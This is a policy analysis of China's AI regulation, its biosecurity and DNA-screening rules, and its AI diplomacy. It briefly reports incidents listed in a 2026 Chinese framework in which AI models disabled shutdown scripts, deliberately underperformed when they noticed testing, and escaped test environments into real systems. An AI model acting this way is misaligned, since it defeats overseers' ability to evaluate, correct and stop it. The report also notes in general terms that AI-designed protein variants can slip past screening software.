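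Because registration applies only to public services, it also misses powerful models that a company trains and uses internally. In a *Science* article that AI Safety in China summarises, Chinese legal scholars and staff of Alibaba and DeepSeek write that the country's rules exempt research and the open-sourcing of models. They suggest a more cautious approach to frontier models because of the "extreme risks" from misuse.

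### Newer rules on companions and agents

Regulators have since written binding rules for AI services that imitate human personalities, which the South China Morning Post reported in July 2026 were to take effect on 15 July. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that minors may not have AI partners, but that companion services remain welcome in principle if they meet certain requirements. These rules address a real harm that involves neither political dissent nor catastrophic risk.

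In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning commission and the industry ministry issued guidelines on AI agents, which list "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Under the guidelines, developers should be able to detect improper behaviour by an agent, intervene, block it and recover from it, and users should have the final say over the agent's autonomous decisions. The press has called them "rules", but they rank lower than the 2023 measures.

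China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Concordia AI's founder Brian Tse believes would be the first in the world. Companies would have to comply with it, so its final tests and pass marks would be much better evidence of Beijing's priorities than the guidelines are.

### The TC260 framework

TC260 published the first AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and has revised it every September since. For the 2025 version, it worked with experts from state institutes, universities and companies including Alibaba and Huawei. Each version lists risks and matches them with technical and administrative countermeasures.

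The passages on loss of control have become more specific every year. In 2024 TC260 wrote that it could not rule out a future AI that acquires resources on its own, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humans for control. In 2025 it added that this could follow a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, and it made preventing loss of control one of its governance principles. It also proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

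By 2026 TC260 was describing reported incidents in which models had disabled shutdown scripts and kept working, deliberately performed worse after noticing they were being tested, or broken out of a test environment into real external systems. The preface also warns that AI has begun to improve itself, and that humans may be unable to foresee or control the speed and direction of its development.

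The framework has covered biological misuse since the first version in 2024, when TC260 warned that AI could make it easier for non-experts to design, make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The 2025 version discusses the danger in more depth, according to Sheehan and Singer. In it, TC260 warns that extremists and terrorists might learn about such weapons from AI systems that retrieve documents while composing an answer. In both versions, TC260 calls on developers to exclude sensitive material on these weapons from training data. This could reduce what a model learns in training, but it would not stop the model from retrieving the same material from a database or online.

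The committee has been better at describing the dangers of open-weight models than at addressing them. In 2025 it warned that criminals could use such models to train malicious ones, but its countermeasure was only to assess more thoroughly how flaws spread from one model to others. In its 2026 text, the committee acknowledges that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that the developer cannot repair every copy.

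None of the framework's three versions binds companies. Since 2025 it has included a five-level risk scale, from "low" to "extremely serious" (SESEC, *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*). A system's grade depends on how intelligent it is, what it is for and how widely people use it. TC260 expects the regulators of individual industries to adapt the scale. Ten days after the 2025 release, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading AI risks.

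In March 2026 TC260 created a permanent AI safety working group, WG9, for this work. Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs it, and its vice-chairs come from the national cyber emergency centre, an industry ministry think tank, a police research institute and a state security-testing centre. At the first meeting Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". AI Safety in China lists the priorities that TC260 published days later: risk grading, company capability, human-like services, agents, safety guardrails, and data protection. These don't include biological misuse, though the work on agents and guardrails could cover parts of loss of control.

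TC260 also issued guidelines on AI emergencies in September 2025. They cover harmful content, data breaches and cyberattacks, and rank incidents in four levels by the importance of the service or data, the business loss and the harm to society. One example at the highest level is large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security. A company is supposed to form a response team, hold drills, monitor its system, suspend the service if necessary and report serious incidents to regulators. The guidelines don't mention AI-assisted biological attacks or a system that escapes control, but a company that has practised shutting down a service and calling the regulator would be better prepared for either.

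### Content control or catastrophic risk?

Many foreign observers see the Chinese system mainly as censorship, and the evidence mostly supports that view of the binding rules. Sheehan and Singer conclude that controlling politically sensitive content has been the core driver of those rules, while concerns about privacy, discrimination and jobs have played a smaller part. The registration tests fit this description. The framework covers nearly every kind of risk, but it too includes threats to ideological security and "cognitive warfare", as OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* points out.

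But a system built for censorship could serve other purposes. The CAC already has the power to hold back a public AI service, a routine for testing models, and offices in every province. It could add questions about dangerous pathogens to the registration tests without waiting for a general AI law. However, testing whether a model refuses such questions would not reveal whether an agent might evade its operators, and it offers little protection once users can retrain an open-weight model.

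Other observers think Beijing is paying more attention to catastrophic risk, and recent statements by its officials support this. On 1 September 2026, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems. Later that month, AI Safety in China ran a headline saying that the regulator had flagged loss of control and the combination of AI with biology.

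Practice is further behind. *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster CNR, cites an official at one of the CAC's technical centres who said that China urgently needed regular professional testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. This admission is more credible than an official claim of success would be, because the official had little to gain from inventing it.

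In a 58-page report of November 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, ranked AI risks by the severity of the harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It gave loss of control a "medium-low" priority because it considered the harm very severe but unlikely in the near term and dependent on immature technology. It ranked data leaks from chatbots in some industries higher, at "medium", because they are likely, though less harmful. CAICT also found that Chinese safety tests concentrate on domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign tests put more emphasis on frontier risks.

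This ranking is one institute's view, not official policy. CAICT recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control, which is reasonable if warning signs appear well before serious harm. It is much less reasonable if capabilities can jump suddenly, as TC260 had warned two months earlier. The incidents in the 2026 framework also make "unlikely in the near term" harder to defend, at least for the milder forms of loss of control.

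CAICT quickly added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields to its own safety benchmark in February 2026. But the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the new categories, and it has usually published its results without naming the models it tested.

On present evidence, China regulates content with binding rules and addresses catastrophic risk mostly with advice. The advice is becoming more detailed, and TC260's record suggests that some of it will become mandatory. The mandatory agent standard is the next good test of whether Beijing is turning to catastrophic risk. The case that it is will be much stronger if the standard includes pass marks for containment and shutdown and the CAC blocks a model that fails them.

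## China's biosecurity laws and the control of laboratories and DNA suppliers

China still has no general AI law, but its general law on biological risk, the Biosecurity Law, has been in force since 15 April 2021. It sets out who may work with dangerous organisms, which authority approves the work and how officials punish violations. The law has a large gap because no article expressly requires companies that make synthetic DNA to check what they are selling or who is buying it.

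### One law for epidemics, genes and weapons

The law covers outbreaks among people, animals and plants, biotechnology research, pathogen laboratories, human genetic resources, invasive species, drug-resistant microbes, bioterrorism and biological weapons. Its definition of biosecurity is broad enough to include "sustainable development in the biological field", in the official English translation in China Daily's *Order of the President of the People's Republic of China* (2020).

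Most countries spread these subjects over many laws. The United States, for example, has one programme for laboratories that hold listed pathogens and separate laws for exports, invasive species and medical research. Comparing "biosecurity" as a whole in the two countries is therefore misleading. If Chinese officials report a rise in biosecurity cases, these might involve live beetles in the post or blood samples sent abroad without a permit, neither of which has much to do with pandemics. It makes more sense to compare the rules for one activity at a time, such as running a pathogen laboratory.

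The broad definition does give biosecurity a high rank in government. Article 10 of the *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (China Daily, 2020) puts the "central leading body for national security" in charge of strategy and of coordinating ministries. This body is the Party's Central National Security Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs.

The law leaves the Central Military Commission to write separate rules for the armed forces, based on the law's principles. Foreign analysts can therefore learn little from the civilian rules about how Chinese military laboratories operate.

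### Who approves what

NPC Observer's *Biosecurity Law of the People’s Republic of China* records that the legislature amended the law in April 2024. The amendment moved approvals for human genetic resources from the science ministry to the National Health Commission. The official English text is still the 2020 version. The table combines the law's main requirements with the export rules.

| Activity | Main requirement | Authority |
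|---|---|---|
| High- or medium-risk biotechnology research | Approval or registration, a risk assessment and an emergency plan; open only to organisations established in China | Science, health and agriculture ministries set the risk classes |
| Opening a pathogen laboratory | Approval or registration; closed to private individuals | Depends on the laboratory's level |
| Experiments on highly pathogenic microbes | A high-level laboratory, and approval for the work itself | Health or agriculture department, provincial or national |
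| Buying or importing listed equipment or biological agents | Registration, so that officials can trace them; closed to private individuals | Departments of the State Council |
| Storing human genetic material, taking it abroad or using it in international research | Approval | National Health Commission |
| Exporting listed dual-use biological items | Licence | Commerce ministry |

The detailed laboratory rules are older than the law. China issued them in 2004, after the SARS epidemic and related laboratory accidents had exposed how weak its controls were, according to *Biosafety status analysis and risk assessment of laboratories from 2021 to 2023*. They sort microbes into four categories and laboratories into four biosafety levels (BSL). The two scales run in opposite directions, since category 1 holds the most dangerous microbes but BSL-4 laboratories are the most secure. Readers used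 to the World Health Organization's traditional risk groups, in which group 1 is the safest, can easily misread the categories in a Chinese document.

High-level laboratories must also take precautions against theft. According to China Daily's translation, the law requires police supervision, and the laboratory's director must approve everyone who enters. The institution running the laboratory must hold emergency drills and report any leak, loss or theft of a highly pathogenic microbe. Its legal representative and the laboratory's director are both responsible for biosecurity.

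### What violations cost

The fines in China Daily's text of 2020 show which violations the drafters thought money would deter.

| Violation | Fine on the violator (yuan) |
|---|---|
| Biotechnology work that the state prohibits | 1 million to 10 million, or 10 to 20 times the illegal gains if these reach 1 million |
| A foreign organisation collecting Chinese genetic material in China, or supplying it abroad | The same |
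| Collecting Chinese genetic material, or using it in international research, without approval | 500,000 to 5 million, or 5 to 10 times the illegal gains if these exceed 1 million |
| Putting used laboratory animals on the market | 200,000 to 1 million, or 5 to 10 times the illegal gains if these reach 200,000 |
| Breaking the safety rules for biotechnology research | 20,000 to 200,000, optional for a first violation without serious consequences |
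| An unapproved experiment on a highly pathogenic microbe, or an experiment in a laboratory of too low a level | None |

An institute that runs a dangerous experiment without approval gets a warning and an order to stop and to destroy or hand over the microbes. If disease spreads or the consequences are otherwise serious, the people responsible lose their posts. Surprisingly, selling used laboratory rabbits carries a larger financial penalty than running the unapproved experiment.

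This doesn't necessarily mean that officials take pathogens lightly. The state owns many of the institutes that do such work, so a fine would mostly move public money around, and a director may fear dismissal more. Prosecutors can also bring criminal charges. But most experiments that break the rules cause no harm, and a warning is a weak deterrent against those.

The law also punishes hospitals and their staff for hiding or delaying reports of an outbreak. Under the same article, police can penalise anyone who spreads "false biosecurity information". A doctor who notices an unfamiliar disease could therefore be punished for staying silent or for speaking about it before officials confirm it.

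China's strict rules on human genetic material mainly protect a national resource and do little to prevent a pandemic. Foreign organisations may not collect or store Chinese samples in China, and Chinese organisations must report to the government and give it a copy of the data before sharing the data with foreigners. Citeline's *China Further Tightens Oversight Of Human Genetic Research* reports that the rules severely restrict foreign companies' development of gene therapies in the country.

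### The gene-edited babies

In November 2018, He Jiankui, a scientist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He said he wanted to make them resistant to HIV. Provincial investigators found that he had forged an ethics approval and evaded supervision. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, and gave two colleagues lighter sentences.

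The court convicted them of practising medicine illegally, because starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo was not a specific crime in China. Ministry rules from 2003 forbade it but carried no serious penalty. Since March 2021, the Criminal Law has allowed up to seven years in prison for implanting a gene-edited or cloned human embryo. The Biosecurity Law requires ethical review of clinical research on new biomedical technologies, and officials can ban scientists from the field for life if they do prohibited work. In 2026 the State Council added more detailed regulations on such research, which require ethics committees and record-keeping. FLCube, in *State Council Introduces 2026 Regulations Governing Clinical Research of Biomedical New Technologies*, expects the regulations to speed up approvals as well.

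The Chinese government can evidently rewrite its rules within two or three years of a public embarrassment. The case is less reassuring about supervision, because the authorities acted only after journalists and He Jiankui himself publicised the experiment. A reckless pathogen experiment that nobody publicised might lead to no reform.

### Exports of biological items

China controls exports more tightly than sales between its own laboratories. On 1 December 2024 the State Council's regulations on exports of dual-use items took effect, together with a single control list from the commerce ministry. They replaced separate rules, including the 2002 regulations on biological items. The list covers pathogens, toxins and some laboratory and production equipment. Exporters have to document who will use an item and for what purpose. They need a licence even for an unlisted item if they know, or should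 know, that the buyer may use it for weapons of mass destruction.

China's export licensing system resembles the Western ones, but China does not belong to the Australia Group, the informal group of governments that agrees common lists of chemical and biological items to control. China's State Council Information Office accuses "a handful of countries" of using nonproliferation as a pretext to keep technology from developing countries. So Beijing accepts export licensing but disputes the right of a small group of governments to write the lists.

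### How DNA screening works

Companies that screen their orders generally work in three steps, which Wang, Sun and Zhang (2025), in *Mechanisms and applications of gene synthesis screening*, describe from American guidance:

1. Software compares the ordered sequence with a database of sequences from controlled pathogens and toxins.
2. If there is a match, the company checks the customer: the institution, the purpose of the order, the person responsible for biosafety and any internal approvals.
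3. If doubts remain, staff ask further questions. They then fill the order, or hold it and report it to the authorities.

International guidance on the second step has become more consistent. Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian (2026), in *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis*, find agreement that companies should verify every customer's identity and apply stricter checks when an order contains a worrying sequence. Companies should also look at resellers and others in the supply chain, since the first buyer may not be the person who uses the DNA.

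Practice varies much more. For *Screening State of Play*, Kane and Parker (2024) approached 56 suppliers and related organisations in 2023, and 18 took part. Only seven regularly or randomly tested whether their screening worked, and very few had a set procedure for reporting a suspicious order to the police. Fifteen of the 18 were the industry's main screening consortium or its members, so the average supplier is probably less careful than those surveyed.

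Screening also has a technical limit because it relies mainly on resemblance to known sequences. AI design tools can produce variants of dangerous proteins that are harder to detect with existing software. Kato, Ndudzo and colleagues (2026) write in *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* that software updates substantially reduce this weakness. They still see a need for customer checks and expert review, since newer detection methods are far from routine.

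### What Chinese suppliers do

Wang and her colleagues, all at Tianjin University, wrote in September 2025 that no country's law clearly required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. China does not appear to have published such a requirement since. China's Biosecurity Law makes organisations responsible for the risks of their own biotechnology work and requires officials to trace listed equipment and agents. The Tianjin researchers think screening could help companies meet these duties, but a general duty of care doesn't specify which database a supplier should use, the minimum sequence length to check or whom to call.

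Some large Chinese suppliers voluntarily follow international rules. GenScript, which has much of its production in China, was one of five companies that founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009. Members agree to screen sequences and customers under a common protocol. The five founders claimed about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity at the time (International Gene Synthesis Consortium, *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*). The synthesis company of the Chinese genomics group BGI had joined by April 2017 (International Gene Synthesis Consortium, 2017).

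The consortium now has only about 40 members. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson et al., 2026) reports that more than 700 suppliers are known worldwide and that outsiders can identify screening at only a small fraction of them. A buyer GenScript turns away can try a smaller company.

The best evidence about the rest of the Chinese industry comes from a survey that ended in March 2025. Zhang (2025), in *Governance of Dual-Use Risks of Synthetic Biology*, found that companies screened orders with different software and minimum lengths, from 50 to 200 nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA) or more. Some updated their databases only once a year. Companies lacked expert judgement and relied too heavily on who the customer was when deciding whether to fill an order. Profit margins were very low, and companies worried about the cost of mandatory screening.

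Zhang found that suppliers applied high standards to international orders but low standards to domestic ones. Export law is a likely reason, since a company that ships the wrong item abroad can lose its licence or face a fine, while domestic shipments had no special requirements. The high standards for exports give foreigners some protection, but China's own population remains exposed to a malicious buyer at home, and an engineered pathogen that spreads between people would not stop at the border. By contrast, ten of the organisations that Kane and Parker interviewed used the same procedure for domestic and foreign orders.

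Zhang's criticism carries more weight because he is a synthetic biologist. He put the Chinese market at 0.9 billion yuan in 2023, about an eighth of the world total, so stricter Chinese screening would narrow the global screening gap but not close it.

### American and European rules, and the dispute over whose rules apply

Western governments have published more guidance than China, but they have not imposed a general legal duty to screen orders either. The United States issued its first guidance in 2010. A 2024 framework would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes a plan to check sequences of at least 200 nucleotides from April 2025 and those of at least 50 from 13 October 2026.

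Neither stage took effect as planned. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days and to extend screening to research without federal money, which makes up an estimated quarter of American research on human pathogens. In September 2026 the government was still promising an update once the revised framework was available, according to ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* page. Bills in Congress and California's legislature would make screening compulsory, according to The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Experts have also called for compulsory screening, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026).

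The European Union controls exports of dual-use items but had no harmonised, mandatory screening system in July 2026, according to Kato and colleagues. Britain issued voluntary guidance in 2024. The Western advantage is mainly more detailed guidance. An American or British supplier that wants to screen has an official document to follow, while Wang and her colleagues describe no Chinese equivalent.

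An American rule could also change how Chinese companies screen orders. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* argues that if the United States required screening from every company selling to American customers, Chinese suppliers would have to comply or lose the largest market. This is plausible for exporters, but they already treat foreign orders more strictly than domestic ones. The rule would do little about orders from Chinese laboratories, unless suppliers found it cheaper to use one system for all orders.

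Wang and her colleagues object to this kind of influence. Under American guidance, suppliers should check customers against US government lists of restricted foreign organisations. A screening service that follows this guidance could delay or refuse a Chinese university's order for harmless DNA because of a trade restriction. Orders may also contain data that cannot legally leave China without a security review, and the 2024 rules are unclear on this. The researchers want China to build its own database, software and platform, and to give local screening priority over foreign services.

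Their complaint about the lists is reasonable, because a buyer who threatens American commercial or military interests is not necessarily one who might start an epidemic. A Chinese system would improve safety if it were as strict as the best foreign ones and covered domestic orders. But years of argument over whose platform to use could delay any change in how domestic orders are handled. China and the United States could avoid much of this problem by agreeing on which sequences need checking while each vets customers on its own territory. *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2026) offers a legal basis for this, arguing that screening is consistent with the convention and recommending that governments align their domestic and international controls.

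### What outsiders can learn about enforcement

China's science ministry penalised six organisations for violations involving human genetic resources, including BGI, the British-Swedish drug maker AstraZeneca and the Chinese contractor WuXi AppTec, Citeline reports. The ministry made the cases public in 2018, before the Biosecurity Law existed. They show that Chinese authorities sometimes punish large companies, both domestic and foreign, but they are poor evidence of how strictly China polices pathogens because they concern only human genetic material.

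The number of high-containment laboratories is uncertain. China built its first standard BSL-3 laboratory in 1987 and had only "a few dozen" with national accreditation by 2025, according to *The study of biosafety risk identification and analysis for facilities*. Its first BSL-4 laboratory came much later, in Wuhan, followed by a second in Harbin. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* cites a count of 3,515 BSL-3 laboratories in 149 countries, with 47% of them (more than 1,600) in the United States.

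The Chinese figure is a count of accredited laboratories, and there is no full worldwide registry against which to check either number. The gap therefore doesn't show that the United States does thirty or forty times as much dangerous work. *The Role of BSL-3 Laboratories in Pandemic Preparedness* cites a survey that searched scientific publications for BSL-3 laboratories and found them concentrated in the United States and China. That method misses laboratories that don't publish, which are the ones a foreign government would worry about most.

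Chinese scientists are often more informative than the official record. The 2025 study of BSL-3 facilities reports a shortage of specialists, weak awareness of biosafety and dependence on expensive imported equipment. It also reports that Chinese institutions focus more on staff, experiments and equipment than on maintaining the building. A ventilation failure can cause a leak even in a laboratory with well-trained staff.

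Laboratory biosafety in China has improved in some ways. Staff at the Wuhan Institute of Virology set up a training and certification programme for users of the BSL-4 laboratory, which Xia, Huang and colleagues (2019) offered as a reference for national standards in *Biosafety Level 4 Laboratory User Training Program, China*. By 2018 Chinese laboratories in general had biosafety management systems, according to the study of Jiaxing, a city in eastern China. But staff may still work unsafely in a laboratory that has such a system, and another study, *Analysis of compliance issues and influencing factors*, treats compliance as a problem in the BSL-2 laboratories of nearby Lishui. BSL-2 laboratories do much of the routine work with less dangerous microbes. Chinese researchers also publish about past laboratory infections, as in *Mining and quantitative evaluation of the laboratory biosafety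 policy in China*.

Foreigners have less evidence about DNA suppliers, both in China and elsewhere. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* notes that there is no agreed way to verify that a company screens effectively. A supplier in Germany told Kane and Parker that authorities there audit it, sometimes without notice. Some companies also have a trusted outsider try to get a forbidden order past their checks. A Chinese regulator could place such test orders within China and publish the share that suppliers caught. The figure would reveal no customer's research and would be much stronger evidence than a company's claim that it screens.

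## China's record in AI diplomacy

Nearly every text that governments have agreed on AI is voluntary, and nobody inspects the signatories. AI diplomacy has no equivalent of the unannounced test order, which can show whether a DNA supplier checks its customers. Analysts therefore have to judge China by what it has signed, how it has voted and what it has proposed. A signature on a vague text is weak evidence because it commits China to almost nothing. Refusals are more informative, and so are specific promises that officials later carry out.

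### The AI summits

| Summit | Who went for China | Main text | China's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Wu Zhaohui, vice minister of science and technology | Bletchley Declaration, by 28 countries and the EU | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Nobody at the leaders' session; a representative at the ministers' session | Seoul Declaration by leaders; ministerial statement by 27 countries and the EU | Signed neither |
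| Paris, February 2025 | Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing, as Xi's special representative | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, by about 60 signatories | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Officials below the rank of vice premier | Summit declaration, by more than 80 countries | Endorsed |

The Bletchley Declaration is probably the strongest statement on catastrophic risk that China has signed alongside Western governments. The signatories accepted that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, deliberate or accidental, and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns. In his speech, Wu insisted that all countries, whatever their size, have an equal right to develop and use AI. A smaller group of governments, which did not include China, also agreed with leading companies at Bletchley to test new models before release.

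The ministers in Seoul were more specific, agreeing to work out thresholds at which a model's risks become severe. Their examples included helping terrorists to make biological weapons and evading human oversight. China sent a representative but did not join the statement. Beijing may have disliked the thresholds, or a process that opened with a leaders' session of mostly American allies. One Chinese developer, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), did sign separate company commitments there.

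The Paris text was easier to sign because it dealt mainly with sustainability, work and access to AI. Britain refused to sign it, partly because it thought the text neglected national security. Zhang Guoqing offered to work with other countries on both development and *anquan* (which can mean safety or security). The New Delhi declaration was voluntary too, and focused on spreading the benefits of AI.

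China has joined the general statements but not the most demanding one. The United States has been no more consistent, signing at Bletchley and Seoul under President Biden, refusing to sign in Paris under President Trump, and then endorsing the New Delhi text.

### Military AI

Governments have discussed military AI mostly at separate meetings, including a series of conferences that the Netherlands and South Korea began in 2023.

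| Occasion | Text | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to action on responsible military AI | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| UN General Assembly, December 2023 | Resolution requesting a report on autonomous weapons | Abstained | In favour |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for action | Attended, did not endorse | Endorsed |
| UN General Assembly, December 2024 | Resolution on military AI and international security | In favour | In favour |
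| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | Declaration, endorsed by 35 of 85 countries present | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

At The Hague, China's ambassador to the Netherlands, Tan Jian, urged countries to work through the UN and not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. Chinese officials have repeated both points ever since.

China's position on autonomous weapons sounds stricter than it is. In 2018 it backed a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. In a 2022 paper for the UN weapons talks in Geneva, it proposed banning "unacceptable" weapons, which it described as lethal, free of human intervention from start to finish, impossible to stop once launched, indiscriminate in killing, and able to learn beyond what their operators expected. Hardly any commander would want such a weapon. If a weapon had to meet all five conditions to be banned, adding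 an off switch would exempt it.

The 2024 blueprint included a passage on keeping humans in control of actions critical to decisions about nuclear weapons. China did not endorse the blueprint in September, yet two months later Xi agreed with Biden that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Beijing may care who writes a rule as much as what is in it. But the blueprint also covered actions that inform a nuclear decision, so China could have objected to that broader wording while accepting the narrower promise.

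In November 2026 China made a gesture of support for the same Dutch-led process. El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Egyptian report based on the South China Morning Post, describes a joint statement in which the Chinese and Dutch foreign ministers backed international governance of military AI and a UN role in it. They also agreed to keep talking about export controls, which gave China a commercial reason to be agreeable because its chipmakers want ASML's machines.

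China's view of transparency would be an obstacle to any binding rule on military AI. In its 2025 arms control white paper, China's State Council Information Office argues that nuclear transparency should be voluntary, and that openness about intentions and policies matters most at present. Other governments can't inspect intentions, and if Beijing applied the same view to AI, it could promise to keep humans in control of its weapons without letting anyone check the software.

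### The United Nations

The UN General Assembly adopted two AI resolutions by consensus in 2024. The United States drafted the first, on safe and trustworthy AI, and China co-sponsored it. China drafted the second, on capacity-building, and the United States was among its more than 140 co-sponsors. The Chinese resolution encourages international help for developing countries to build skills and infrastructure and gain access to AI. It covers only civilian AI and puts no duties on companies that build frontier models. In December 2024, China and Zambia set up a group of governments at the UN to promote AI capacity-building.

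A UN General Assembly resolution of August 2025 created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality. They publish a yearly summary of the evidence, which covers only civilian uses of AI. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the members, two of them Chinese and two American, by 117 votes to 2. China voted in favour, while the United States and Paraguay voted against.

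That vote shows that China is willing to let an international body assess AI risks, at least one that can't demand information from Chinese companies. It also let Beijing look cooperative without giving up much, while Washington objected.

The resolution scheduled the Global Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. China treats these UN meetings as more important than its talks with the United States. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, asked in September 2026 whether the bilateral dialogue was enough to govern AI worldwide, said the UN should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

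This preference serves China's interests, because developing countries hold most of the votes at the UN and many of them share China's complaints about technology restrictions. But it isn't only self-interest, since a rule that China and the United States wrote alone would not bind the many other countries where people can download an open-weight model.

### What China has proposed

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. Its safety proposals include testing AI systems according to their level of risk, making them easier to explain and predict, and keeping them under human control. It also supports discussion of an international AI institution within the UN. It opposes exclusive groups of countries and the disruption of the supply of AI technology through "unilateral coercive measures", a phrase Chinese officials use to mean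 American chip controls.

The phrase about human control therefore appeared in a Chinese government proposal almost three years before Xi's speech of July 2026.

Premier Li Qiang presented a longer action plan in Shanghai in July 2025. Its 13 points cover computing infrastructure, data, open-source software, energy use, help for developing countries and safety. On safety, China proposed that countries assess risks, share information about threats, develop ways to respond to emergencies and make AI services traceable. The plan includes no common test, no deadline and no body to check whether countries take these steps.

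Li also proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. A year later, China and its partners signed the agreement to create it, and the next day Xi opened the Shanghai conference in person for the first time.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

WAICO's 29 founding members include China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) also lists Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela, and counts 10 African and 12 Asian members. The United States did not sign, and these figures leave room for at most one member from Western Europe, North America or Oceania besides Cuba.

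The organisation's role under the agreement is to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". Xinhua's summary includes no power to inspect companies or penalise members, no budget, no number of ratifications needed for the agreement to take effect, and no specific duty on safety. The summary is short, so the agreement may contain some of these provisions. But a power to inspect AI developers in every member country would be rare for an international organisation, and China would have had good reason to publicise it.

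Much of the evidence supports the view that WAICO is mainly about development and influence. Most of the known founding countries import their advanced AI, so they value cheap models, training and computing power more than limits on frontier systems. China gains a headquarters, a group of friendly governments and a chance to spread its technical standards. It can also present itself as a more open AI power than the United States. When the United States signed an AI supply-chain agreement with nine countries in November 2026, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning objected to closed and exclusive groups (曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*).

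WAICO could still adopt safety rules. Countries that rely on Chinese open-weight models have good reason to want warning of dangerous flaws in them, and WAICO could require its members to share such warnings. It could also help governments that have no way of collecting reports of AI accidents. China appears to be the only founder with several companies near the frontier, so any serious obligation would fall mostly on Chinese companies. If Beijing accepted such an obligation, that would be much better evidence of its intentions than the agreement's stated aims.

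For now, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) looks more like a development body. Even if it set strict rules, it would do little about the race between the United States and China, because American developers would be outside it.

### The talks with Washington

The two governments often describe the same meeting differently.

| Meeting | Chinese account | American account |
|---|---|---|
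| Geneva, May 2024 | Objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI; backed the UN as the main channel | Raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Agreement to launch a government dialogue on AI | Talks on a "protocol", especially to keep models away from non-state actors |
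| Washington, September 2026 | An incident channel and a "China-US AI Dialogue" | The same, under the name "Super Intelligence Dialogue" |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Closer communication on AI risks; AI to remain under human control | Remarks by Trump on "joint guardrails" and by his treasury secretary on military AI |

In Geneva, officials from the White House and State Department met a Chinese team led by Yang Tao of the foreign ministry. The meeting produced no joint statement, and there was no second session. The nuclear understanding in Lima was more substantial, but it had no way to check compliance. Both countries probably wanted to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons in human hands anyway, so neither gave up much by agreeing.

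Little else followed until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. By then Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from public release because hackers could exploit it. According to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the protocol on American television, and the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed days later that the leaders had agreed to a dialogue. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested handling chip export disputes in separate meetings to improve the atmosphere.

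China and the United States held the first session in September as part of their trade negotiations, under Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (秦, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry announced it as the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism. He Lifeng is senior enough to give orders to ministries, unlike the diplomats in Geneva, but the main AI regulator, the CAC, answers to a different leader. The arrangement also means that disputes over tariffs and chips could disrupt the AI safety talks.

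Days later Xi visited Washington, where the leaders endorsed the dialogue and agreed to set up the incident channel. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* compares the two governments' statements and finds them similar except in what they call the technology. The White House said both leaders would use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", but China's foreign ministry kept writing "AI" in its account. The difference matters only if the two sides come to mean different technologies. For instance, a channel for "super intelligence" incidents might exclude an accident with an ordinary chatbot.

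### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

The accounts diverged much more in November. According to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (2026), Xi called on both countries to guard against AI risks together and ensure AI always remains under human control. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese statement also promised more cooperation on AI, when Washington had not yet published its own account.

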